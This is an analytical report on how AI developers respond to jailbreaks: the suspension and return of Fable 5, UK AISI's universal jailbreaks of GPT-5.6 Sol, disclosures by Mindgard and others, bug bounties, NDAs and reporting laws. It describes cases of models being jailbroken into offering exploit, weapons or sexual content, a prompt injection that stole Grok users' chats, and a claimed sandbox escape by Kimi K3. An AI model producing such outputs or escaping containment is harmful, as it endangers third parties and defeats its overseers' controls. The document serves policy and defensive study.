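| Find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 | Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and other weaker models that it does not name |
| Write the single exploit demonstration | All eight tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

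The exploit result is more striking because the list includes small and old models. It doesn't show that Haiku 4.5 could have found all the vulnerabilities by itself, since Anthropic named only three models for that task. Anthropic also gave no success rates, so readers can't tell a model that succeeded once in many tries from one that succeeded every time.

Moussouris agreed that the finding did not justify an export control, and objected to calling it a jailbreak. People who defend software have to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and the researchers had asked for exactly that. In her first article for Luta Security, she predicted that any attempt to block such requests would only make the model worse for defenders.

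About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that removing the models would hurt defenders while foreign models kept improving. The signatories' number and experience give their argument some weight, but they don't establish what was in the Amazon report, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

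The letter is also in tension with Anthropic's claim at launch that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. If that claim was true, a jailbreak that exposed all those capabilities would be serious, even if the one from Amazon was not. Anthropic could consistently defend Fable 5 only by arguing that its safeguards still blocked the capabilities that other models lacked.

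If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 can do what Fable 5 did, the jailbreak may have added nothing, or, as Jassy's warning to Bessent suggests, several models already on the market may deserve more concern. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had recently used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. Jenkins opposed the controls and thought governments should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack. His demonstration could equally support stricter rules for every developer, but it gives little support to controls on only one developer's models.

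### Other possible reasons for the order

The government was already in dispute with Anthropic, which had asked for exemptions in a Pentagon contract to stop the military from using its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged that label in court. Sacks denied that these disputes had anything to do with the export controls, but Senator Warner told CyberScoop that hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about the administration's motives.

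Officials were also worried about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports identified as the company, said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

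A person familiar with the matter told the news outlet Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the concern influenced the order, patching Fable 5 could not have resolved it, because a filter on the public model would not stop someone with access to Mythos, the restricted model.

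Even Anthropic's request for an outside opinion may have made things worse. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement might have contributed to the order. A developer that wants an independent review to persuade a government would do well to agree on the reviewer with that government first, though there may be no time during a crisis.

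These other disputes make the case a poor guide to how serious a jailbreak must be before a government suspends a model. The Amazon report probably triggered the order, since Jassy's call came just one day earlier, but officials might have treated the same report differently if it had concerned another company.

### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic's senior technical staff had arrived in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. The government then allowed Mythos 5 back before Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were those that operate and defend critical US infrastructure, on 26 June.

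This order makes sense if the aim was to limit harm. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could name each organisation and assess how much its work mattered. However, defenders outside the approved group had to wait longer, and other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting on 30 June.

Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier against the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks over 99 per cent of cases, but this figure applies only to "the specific technique described". In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

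The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's testing is more independent than Anthropic's own, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and it includes no figures. If the account is accurate, the result is odd, because the Commerce Department had forced the withdrawal of a model that its own experts considered unusually well protected.

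The new classifier may therefore have mattered more for ending the dispute than for making the model safer. Sacks had asked for a patch, and Anthropic supplied one. But Lutnick also attached conditions, and Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

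Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

- Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- Anthropic will notify the government when it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power will support joint research.
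- Anthropic will help develop a voluntary security standard for all developers of frontier models.

It also promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it said it would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It planned to use the severity scale to make that assessment. It opened its HackerOne reporting programme at the same time.

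Early access is probably the most useful of these commitments, because evaluators can report a jailbreak before anyone outside the company depends on the model. But testing before launch can miss problems. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Amazon still found one within days. The commitment to notify the government has no stated deadline, so officials may again hear about a jailbreak from someone else first.

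### The costs of the suspension and the patch

Fable 5 was on the market for three days and then unavailable for more than 18. Anthropic described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users still had Opus 4.8, so many of them lost only what Fable 5 did better. Some security teams lost more. Glasswing partners, whose work had been to find flaws before attackers did, also lost access to Mythos 5.

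The suspension stopped people from using the jailbreak on Fable 5. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, it hardly inconvenienced attackers who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers did, because they could use GPT-5.5 instead. The stronger argument for the suspension is that the technique might also have worked on harder tasks, and suspending the model removed that risk while the government and Anthropic investigated. This argument was reasonable for the first few days but became less convincing as testing continued, particularly since Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity and code repair requests to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable 5 running for everything else.

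A lasting drawback of the patch was that it caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic admitted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about restrictions in the first version.

Moussouris considered her prediction confirmed. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that the organisations most in need of help would never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expected other US developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards so that the government would not single them out.

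She had also written that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour. Anthropic did block the reported technique almost completely in its own tests, but the change also hindered defenders, as she had predicted. How much it hindered them depends on the false positive rate for code repair, which Anthropic has not published. Her example of a biology filter that flagged flatulent bees does not help estimate that rate.

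Moussouris also suspected that attackers could learn from a refusal itself, as UK AISI's automated attack on earlier classifiers had already shown. Fable 5 notifies users whenever it passes a request to Opus 4.8, which is fair to honest users but gives attackers the same information. The 30-day logs partly address this because Anthropic can search them for accounts that keep testing the model's limits.

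Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 when it announced the model's return, and FAR.AI did not find one in 1,500 attacks. This does not show that the suspension made such a jailbreak harder to find, because the bounty had found none before the suspension.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available

UK AISI's findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's rival model, appeared more serious. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, summarises them from OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's testing and risks. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used tools to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits, and they did not appear to make the model less capable.

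In Anthropic's terms, those jailbreaks were of the most concerning kind, while the Amazon researchers' technique was minor. Yet no similar export control order followed, and OpenAI later released Sol broadly. Callahan's *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* criticises that decision and adds that the security company Irregular had confirmed the model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in deployed systems.

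OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks that UK AISI reported and took measures against them before the release, according to Penligent. In the system card, OpenAI says it also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. OpenAI also argued that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain, so one successful jailbreak might not be enough.

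The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, uses the same reasoning to explain why the Fable 5 jailbreak probably wasn't a practical danger, since knowing about a weakness in some code is only part of carrying out an attack. This defence suits Fable 5 better than Sol, because the Amazon researchers got help with an early step and did much of the rest by hand, whereas UK AISI's jailbreaks of Sol reportedly kept working through long tasks.

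Blocking the reported attacks also doesn't show how well the safeguards would handle new ones. The Decoder reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak of the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. GPT-5.5 was nevertheless on public sale in June, when the government ordered Fable 5 off the market.

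Timing may explain some of the difference. UK AISI reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI before the launch, so the company could work on them without withdrawing anything from customers. Officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak after the model was public. Their source was the head of a company that had invested at least $13 billion in the model's developer.

The government also had more control over Sol's early use. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI first offered the GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the US government had approved, with a wider release to follow within weeks. If a serious jailbreak had appeared during that preview, OpenAI could have paused access for a short list of known organisations while it fixed the problem. Anthropic had used a similar approach for Mythos 5, but it opened Fable 5 to everyone on the first day.

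## Making a statement, or ignoring the episode

A developer also has to decide whether to comment publicly on a jailbreak. Users, customers and officials usually can't see a patch or a closed account, so a statement may be their only evidence of how the developer responded. Only some statements are specific enough for outsiders to check.

### Four kinds of statement

A developer can respond with a general assurance, which commits it to nothing specific. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, did this in September 2026. In July, the AI security testing company Mindgard had found that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm into discussing biological weapons and assassinations. Moonshot welcomed outside contributions and was in talks with Mindgard, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of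 a BBC report. Moonshot also showed the BBC part of an email in which it told Mindgard that its model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests.

A reader could check almost none of this, because Moonshot gave no figure and didn't describe the tests. A model that refuses nearly every plain request can also still fail against a good jailbreak. Mindgard could confirm the talks, but it said Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked for comment. Mindgard had emailed Moonshot on 27 July, written again about a week later and published a blog post on 12 September. By 30 September Moonshot had opened an investigation, as Mathrubhumi's *ജൈവായുധ നിർമാണത്തിന് എഐയുടെ സഹായം?* (2026) reported in India. Mindgard's claim was also incomplete, since it had not shown that Kimi's answers would work in practice.

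When a developer says it has acted, it names something it has changed. On 24 October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking abilities of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the change to general fears about AI-assisted hacking, not to a particular jailbreak. Outsiders will be able to check Moonshot's claim because the company plans to publish the model's weights (its parameters). Anyone with enough hardware can then give the old and new models the same hacking tasks. They should also retrain the new model to see how easily the missing skills come back.

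A developer can also dispute the claim, as Anthropic did when Pliny announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026. Disputes about a hosted model are hard to settle because only the developer has the logs. A dispute in August 2026 was easier to investigate, although it concerned an escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), not a jailbreak. Frontier Security, a US research company, said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a sandbox made with free software from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the institute replied that the software had no inherent vulnerability, that Frontier had offered no evidence, and that Frontier's configuration had caused the problem. Both the software and the model are free to download, so other testers could repeat the experiment if Frontier published its settings.

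The most informative reply is a technical account that includes tests. xAI gave one in July 2025, after Grok's account on X began posting what the company called "undesired responses". Its engineers ran ablations, removing or changing parts of Grok's instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. Willison (2025) reproduced the company's explanation and the three instructions it blamed, one of which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". A few days later Willison recorded xAI's changes to the system prompt of its new model, Grok 4, including an instruction not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later had to expand another of the new instructions.

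Readers could see the exact wording of those changes and try the model themselves. However, xAI was explaining its own faulty instructions, which it could publish without giving attackers much help. A developer can't be as open about a working jailbreak, but it can still publish comparison tests, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, or success rates from before and after a patch.

### What developers decline to count

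A developer can save itself from answering some claims individually by announcing what it doesn't count as a failure. Anthropic excludes the extraction of system prompts, for example, because it doesn't regard that as a cybersecurity risk. It has also published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block:

- They should block all requests for prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station.
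- They should also block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- They should allow many lower-risk requests, apart from those that fall in the safety margin.
- They should allow ordinary defensive work, such as debugging or setting up a firewall.

These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games or solving captchas, although Anthropic blocks some of these with other classifiers. Anyone who sees a screenshot of a supposed jailbreak can compare it with the list. The classifiers would have failed if the screenshot showed working ransomware, but not if it only showed an explanation of a famous old vulnerability.

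But Anthropic published its list of exclusions weeks after disputing Pliny's claim, which included a system prompt. Exclusions are more convincing when a developer announces them before anyone claims a jailbreak, because it can't have chosen them to dismiss an embarrassing claim.

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounties for AI products. Its criteria, published in October (Google, 2023), also exclude harmful uses already possible with other tools and harmful questions whose answers are already online. The last two exclusions are much like the capability gain test in the 2026 severity scales.

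About a year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for the exclusion. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is difficult. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully fixing them may be infeasible.

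The first reason holds for explicit lyrics but not for weapons instructions, where the likely victim is someone outside the conversation. The other two are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify ignoring a serious one. Google doesn't claim they do. It acknowledges that jailbreaks have real, negative effects and says it is constantly working on better defences.

When Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025, it again excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's explanation that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google instead asks people to report such issues through each product's feedback tools, with details of the model and the context. This keeps the bounty team free to handle attacks such as stealing another user's data, but because the feedback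 is private, outsiders can't see which jailbreaks Google knows about.

Google also points out that a company may have nothing to say yet because its staff cannot tell whether a report is wrong or the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, someone who tries 50 times has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). An honest "we could not reproduce this" is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also says how many times it tried.

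### Grok 4.5

xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, as Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported. Forkast, a technology news site, criticised the company for releasing it without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and risks. That month, Grok 4.5 became the subject of a public jailbreak claim. There is no known public response from the company to it.

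SpaceXAI published a model card on 14 July and revised it on 20 July, but neither version mentions the claim. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.73 per cent of the requests it should have refused when testers attacked it with a broad set of jailbreaks. It describes the remaining failures as "cases for ongoing monitoring and patching". This assurance is general and doesn't identify a jailbreak or give a date for any patch.

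The 0.73 per cent figure is hard to interpret because SpaceXAI doesn't list the attacks or give the number of attempts. It is also an average. Suppose testers try 1,000 techniques, and seven work on every request while the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.7 per cent, but anyone who learns one of the seven can get whatever they ask for. Some universal jailbreaks could therefore exist despite such a low average, but probably not the hundreds that FAR.AI found in the same model. FAR.AI and SpaceXAI must have used very different attacks, settings or definitions of success.

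Published figures are more useful when outsiders can compare them with something. In the first version of the card, SpaceXAI gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of zero on a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, because Anthropic's models had refused the tasks. The revision changed the score to 78.1 per cent, and SpaceXAI said it had taken rivals' results from their own system cards, using scores without safeguards where it could. Any reader could have spotted the problem by checking Anthropic's card. The jailbreak figure did not change between versions, and nobody outside SpaceXAI can check it in this way.

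Mindgard found a separate jailbreak of Grok's image generator, in which a simple prompt produced pictures of nude women and bloody body parts without explicitly asking for them. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment. Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it, but Mindgard had a video of it working the previous weekend and said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI might have patched the flaw since then, or Axios might have needed more attempts.

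A company that says nothing may still have patched the flaw. The best way to check is to repeat the technique many times on the same service. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports such a check on another Grok flaw, a prompt injection that let attackers steal users' chats. The attack still worked on 20 August, although xAI had known about it since June. xAI might have tried and failed to fix it, but its users were still exposed.

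### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a public jailbreak claim followed almost immediately. Moonshot is not known to have responded publicly to that claim either. Its comments to the BBC two months later concerned Mindgard's findings.

Moonshot offered K3 only as a hosted model at first. It published the weights on 27 July, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). It therefore had 11 days to retrain the model or postpone the download before copies were out of its control.

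Moonshot still controls its own service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, tested the model on that service with a filter active and on another company's servers without one. Two people who report on "Kimi K3" may therefore have tested it under different safeguards. Moonshot could also have strengthened its filter after the jailbreak claim without announcing it.

Attackers may not have needed a jailbreak to use Kimi K3 for cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. If a model attempts these tasks when asked, patching one jailbreak prompt adds little protection. Moonshot would have had to improve the safeguards as a whole, or reduce what the model could do, as it later said it had done with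 K3.1 Pro.

### Reasons to ignore a jailbreak

The most persuasive reason is that the jailbreak gives attackers very little, provided the developer has chosen a fair baseline. K3 shows how easily an unfair baseline could mislead. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. On 41 exploit tasks, K3 never got full control of the target program, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

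Comparing K3 with the US models understates its risk, because UK AISI and CAISI had turned off those models' safeguards for the tests, which ordinary attackers couldn't do. The strongest open-weight model attackers could already download was GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11. K3 therefore gave them some additional capability, and Moonshot could not have used the results to justify ignoring a jailbreak that made the model more useful to them.

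A reply, like a takedown, can also draw attention to the jailbreak, which rewards the person who posted it. This matters most while few people have seen the jailbreak. Once several outlets have covered it, as they had when OpenAI gave its one-line statement about GODMODE, refusing to explain does little to limit attention.

Developers also receive too many claims to answer each one. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its bounty, even though jailbreaks were excluded, and only about one in six led a product team to make a change. A developer can reasonably ignore weak claims if it has a reliable way to find the serious ones. Saying in advance what it will investigate also helps keep people from taking every unanswered post as an admission.

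The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, but this is a better reason not to promise a fix than to say nothing. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so many people will use it through a hosting company, which can add a filter if it knows about the problem. The developer can also warn businesses that run their own copies, and change the next model. If the weights aren't public yet, there are no copies to recall, so the developer doesn't have this reason to stay silent.

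### Reasons to respond

If users hear only from the person who broke the model, they may misjudge the risk and either ignore a serious flaw or avoid a model that is safe enough for their purposes. Osmani, a commentator on software, praised Grok 4.5's engineering but wanted SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards and governance so that people could adopt the model "without reservation". A business choosing a model needs to know whether a jailbreak affects the API or only the chatbot, and whether it has to add its own filter. Usually only the developer can answer these questions quickly.

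A mild demonstration may also come from a flaw that allows much more harmful outputs. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that the Grok image technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, and that he suspected further testing would find "worse stuff". He said that once the Kimi jailbreak worked, the model would discuss anything and even suggest other dangerous subjects. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has an interest in these warnings, and Garraghan had only a suspicion about Grok. But SpaceXAI is in a much better position to test it. A developer should rule out more serious outputs before it decides that a jailbreak is too trivial to mention.

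Officials are another audience for a developer's statement, and in the Fable 5 case they acted a day after hearing about the flaw from Amazon's chief executive. In an article for Just Security, a law and security policy site, a former US State Department official argues that American developers evaluate their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers do neither. Moonshot makes that argument easier to believe when it doesn't answer public claims about its models. But the generalisation has exceptions, since SpaceXAI is American and released Grok 4.5 without a model card. Governments can also withhold findings. The same official recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results were then held up inside the government.

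The case for responding is strongest when the claim is credible, people are relying on the model, and the developer knows something users don't. Even before it has a patch, the developer could confirm that it has reproduced the jailbreak, name the affected products and say when it will give another update. If the technique doesn't help attackers and hardly anyone has seen it, an internal record is probably enough.

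### When the law requires a report

Some laws and codes require developers to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its incident rules cover the most capable models. California's SB 53 binds large developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require reports to public authorities, not to users, so a company can comply without making a public statement.

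| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving its model, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, a serious cybersecurity breach, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
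| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined largely as in California after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours |

A jailbreak that has harmed nobody would not normally qualify under any of these rules. Most of the EU code's triggers require actual harm. A cybersecurity breach can count before it causes harm, but a user who talks a model into answering a forbidden question has not broken into the developer's systems. California covers one kind of incident even if nobody is hurt, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but a jailbreak doesn't fit that description because the user is deceiving the model.

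California's SB 53 might not require a developer to report even a harmful jailbreak. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If someone used a jailbroken model to disable one hospital's computers, the developer might have to report it within two days under the EU code but not at all under SB 53.

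News reports can make these reporting duties look broader than they are. OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) classifies a jailbreak of an earlier Grok model as an "AI incident" because the model had produced instructions for making weapons and toxins. The label is for a database and creates no duty to report.

SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with the law. A developer in California therefore has no general duty to answer someone who posts a jailbreak, but it could break the law by falsely claiming to have fixed one that helps people make biological weapons.

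## Working with the people who break models

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, keep it, sell it or report it. Developers generally prefer a private report, because they can start on a patch before other people have the technique. But they have to give finders a reason to report. Some finders want money, while others want credit, early access to models, or the freedom to publish.

Developers' arrangements with people who break their models range from an email address for reports to employment. Closer arrangements tend to give these people more money and information, but less freedom to talk about what they find.

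| Arrangement | What the finder gains | What the finder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting address | A chance of getting the flaw fixed | Time, often with no pay and no promise of a reply |
| Bug bounty | A chance of a prize | Usually the right to publish without permission |
| Invited testing before launch | Early access and technical cooperation | Control over when, and how much, the public learns |
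| Paid contract | Steadier income | Some independence from the developer |
| Employment | A salary and access to internal systems | Most of the freedom to speak publicly about the work |

### Reporting addresses

SpaceXAI's bug bounty excludes problems with its models and tells people to email them to a safety address. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed it about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), which he wrote with Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI.

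They also tried the feedback tools Google offers instead of a jailbreak bounty. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but Google doesn't acknowledge the report or let the user track it. Another form is for reporting content that is illegal in the user's country, with a warning that a report may not lead to any action.

Both tools let the user describe the answer a jailbreak produced, but not the jailbreak itself. This makes the user's report much less useful, because a developer needs to know how a technique works to train a classifier against it.

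Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 has better terms. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. This is close to coordinated disclosure in ordinary software, where the finder tells the developer first and allows time for a fix before publishing. However, the programme doesn't pay, and it doesn't accept reports of jailbreaks for biological weapons.

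Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made the cybersecurity programme more open because of outside pressure, not because cyberattacks are the more serious risk. The timing supports their view, since Anthropic opened the programme as Fable 5 returned from its government-ordered suspension. Anthropic may also have worried more about publishing methods that could extract weapons information from other companies' models.

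Anthropic has promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, which should help with launch-day jailbreaks because they can spread overnight. Monitoring shortens the wait before someone reads a report, but it doesn't make a patch faster to build. Anthropic could show how well the monitoring works by publishing how long after a report it usually sends the first human reply and makes the first change to its safeguards.

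### Bug bounties and public challenges

Only selected participants could join Anthropic's first large test of its Constitutional Classifiers, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company put a demonstration system online and invited the public to attack it. The demonstration had eight levels, and at each one participants had to get the system to answer a question about chemical weapons.

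Anthropic reported that 339 people took part over about a week, exchanging more than 300,000 messages with the model and spending an estimated 3,700 hours. The first person to pass all eight levels did so after about five days. Four people eventually passed them all, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. The payments averaged about $15 per hour spent attacking the model, but almost all the participants earned nothing.

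The challenge was a cheap way for Anthropic to learn that its system could be broken. It also showed that doing so took considerable effort, even with hundreds of people trying. But it can't establish how long a well-funded criminal would need, since such a person might work for months and would have no reason to submit the result.

In Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), Pliny recalled that people on Twitter had urged them to take part in the challenge. Pliny adapted an old prompt for Claude 3 Opus, which they said Anthropic had already trained heavily against, and passed about four of the eight levels before hitting a fault in the interface. According to the podcast's summary, Pliny then called on Anthropic to release the challenge data.

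Participants in a challenge like this produce thousands of attacks that the developer can use for training. Publishing them would help other developers and academics train their own classifiers, but it would also give attackers a large collection of attempts to study, some of them successful. Anthropic could have released only the failed attempts, but attackers might have learned from those too.

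OpenAI has concentrated its jailbreak bounties on biology. It announced one in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and another the following month for GPT-5. In both, it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A team that answered all ten using several jailbreaks could win $10,000. OpenAI invited biology testers it already trusted, took applications from other people with relevant experience, and required participants to sign an NDA. It later ran a biology bounty for GPT-5.5.

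A tester competing for a prize that goes only to the first finder risks earning nothing. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol costs more than $14,000. A tester who spent $14,000 pursuing a $25,000 prize would need a 56 per cent chance of winning to break even (14,000 ÷ 25,000 = 0.56). The estimate concerns a later model and different tests, so the real odds could be better or worse, but someone motivated mainly by money might well choose different work.

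### Secrecy terms

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that route is a closed bounty. Anyone who finds one has to apply, be accepted and sign an NDA before submitting anything.

Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A participant who breaks the model therefore can't announce it without permission, and outsiders have to rely on the developer to learn whether anyone succeeded.

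Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak prompt secret, even after patching the model against it. But, as with silent patches, that doesn't justify hiding that someone found a jailbreak, how serious it was, or how long the patch took.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to such agreements in general. She asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they might not be paid. People who found flaws in ordinary software traditionally kept quiet for a few months while the company worked on a fix, but they could still warn others who were affected.

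Secrecy may also discourage capable people from taking part. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, comments on the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical. One user who was interested in the subject wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Some objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. Forum comments can't show how many good testers stayed away, and OpenAI could still have received many strong applications.

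More money doesn't necessarily produce private reports either. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a $500,000 red-teaming challenge alongside its open-weight gpt-oss models, asking people worldwide to find and report new risks. Pliny published a jailbreak almost immediately and claimed to have obtained material on methamphetamine, petrol bombs, the nerve agent VX and malware. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) contrasts this public post with the private submission OpenAI had hoped for.

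A private report would have been less useful for these models than for a hosted one, because OpenAI could not change copies that people had already downloaded. The challenge was also meant to find novel risks, so a familiar kind of jailbreak might not have won anything. OpenAI had already tested the models on standard jailbreak benchmarks and said they performed about as well as its o4-mini model.

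### Invited testers, contractors and employees

Developers also ask specialists to test models before launch. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says his team has spent two years working with most of the leading developers, including OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The team has jailbroken every frontier model it tested, although the developers' engineering work has made the attacks much harder.

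This kind of testing lets a developer patch a flaw before customers depend on the model. Testers may get technical help and access that ordinary users don't have. In return, they usually accept limits on what they can publish.

Even well-connected testers can't make a developer act. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models before launch for many frontier developers, and he has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. An invited tester therefore gets a hearing more easily than a stranger who emails the developer, but may have no more control over what the developer does about the finding.

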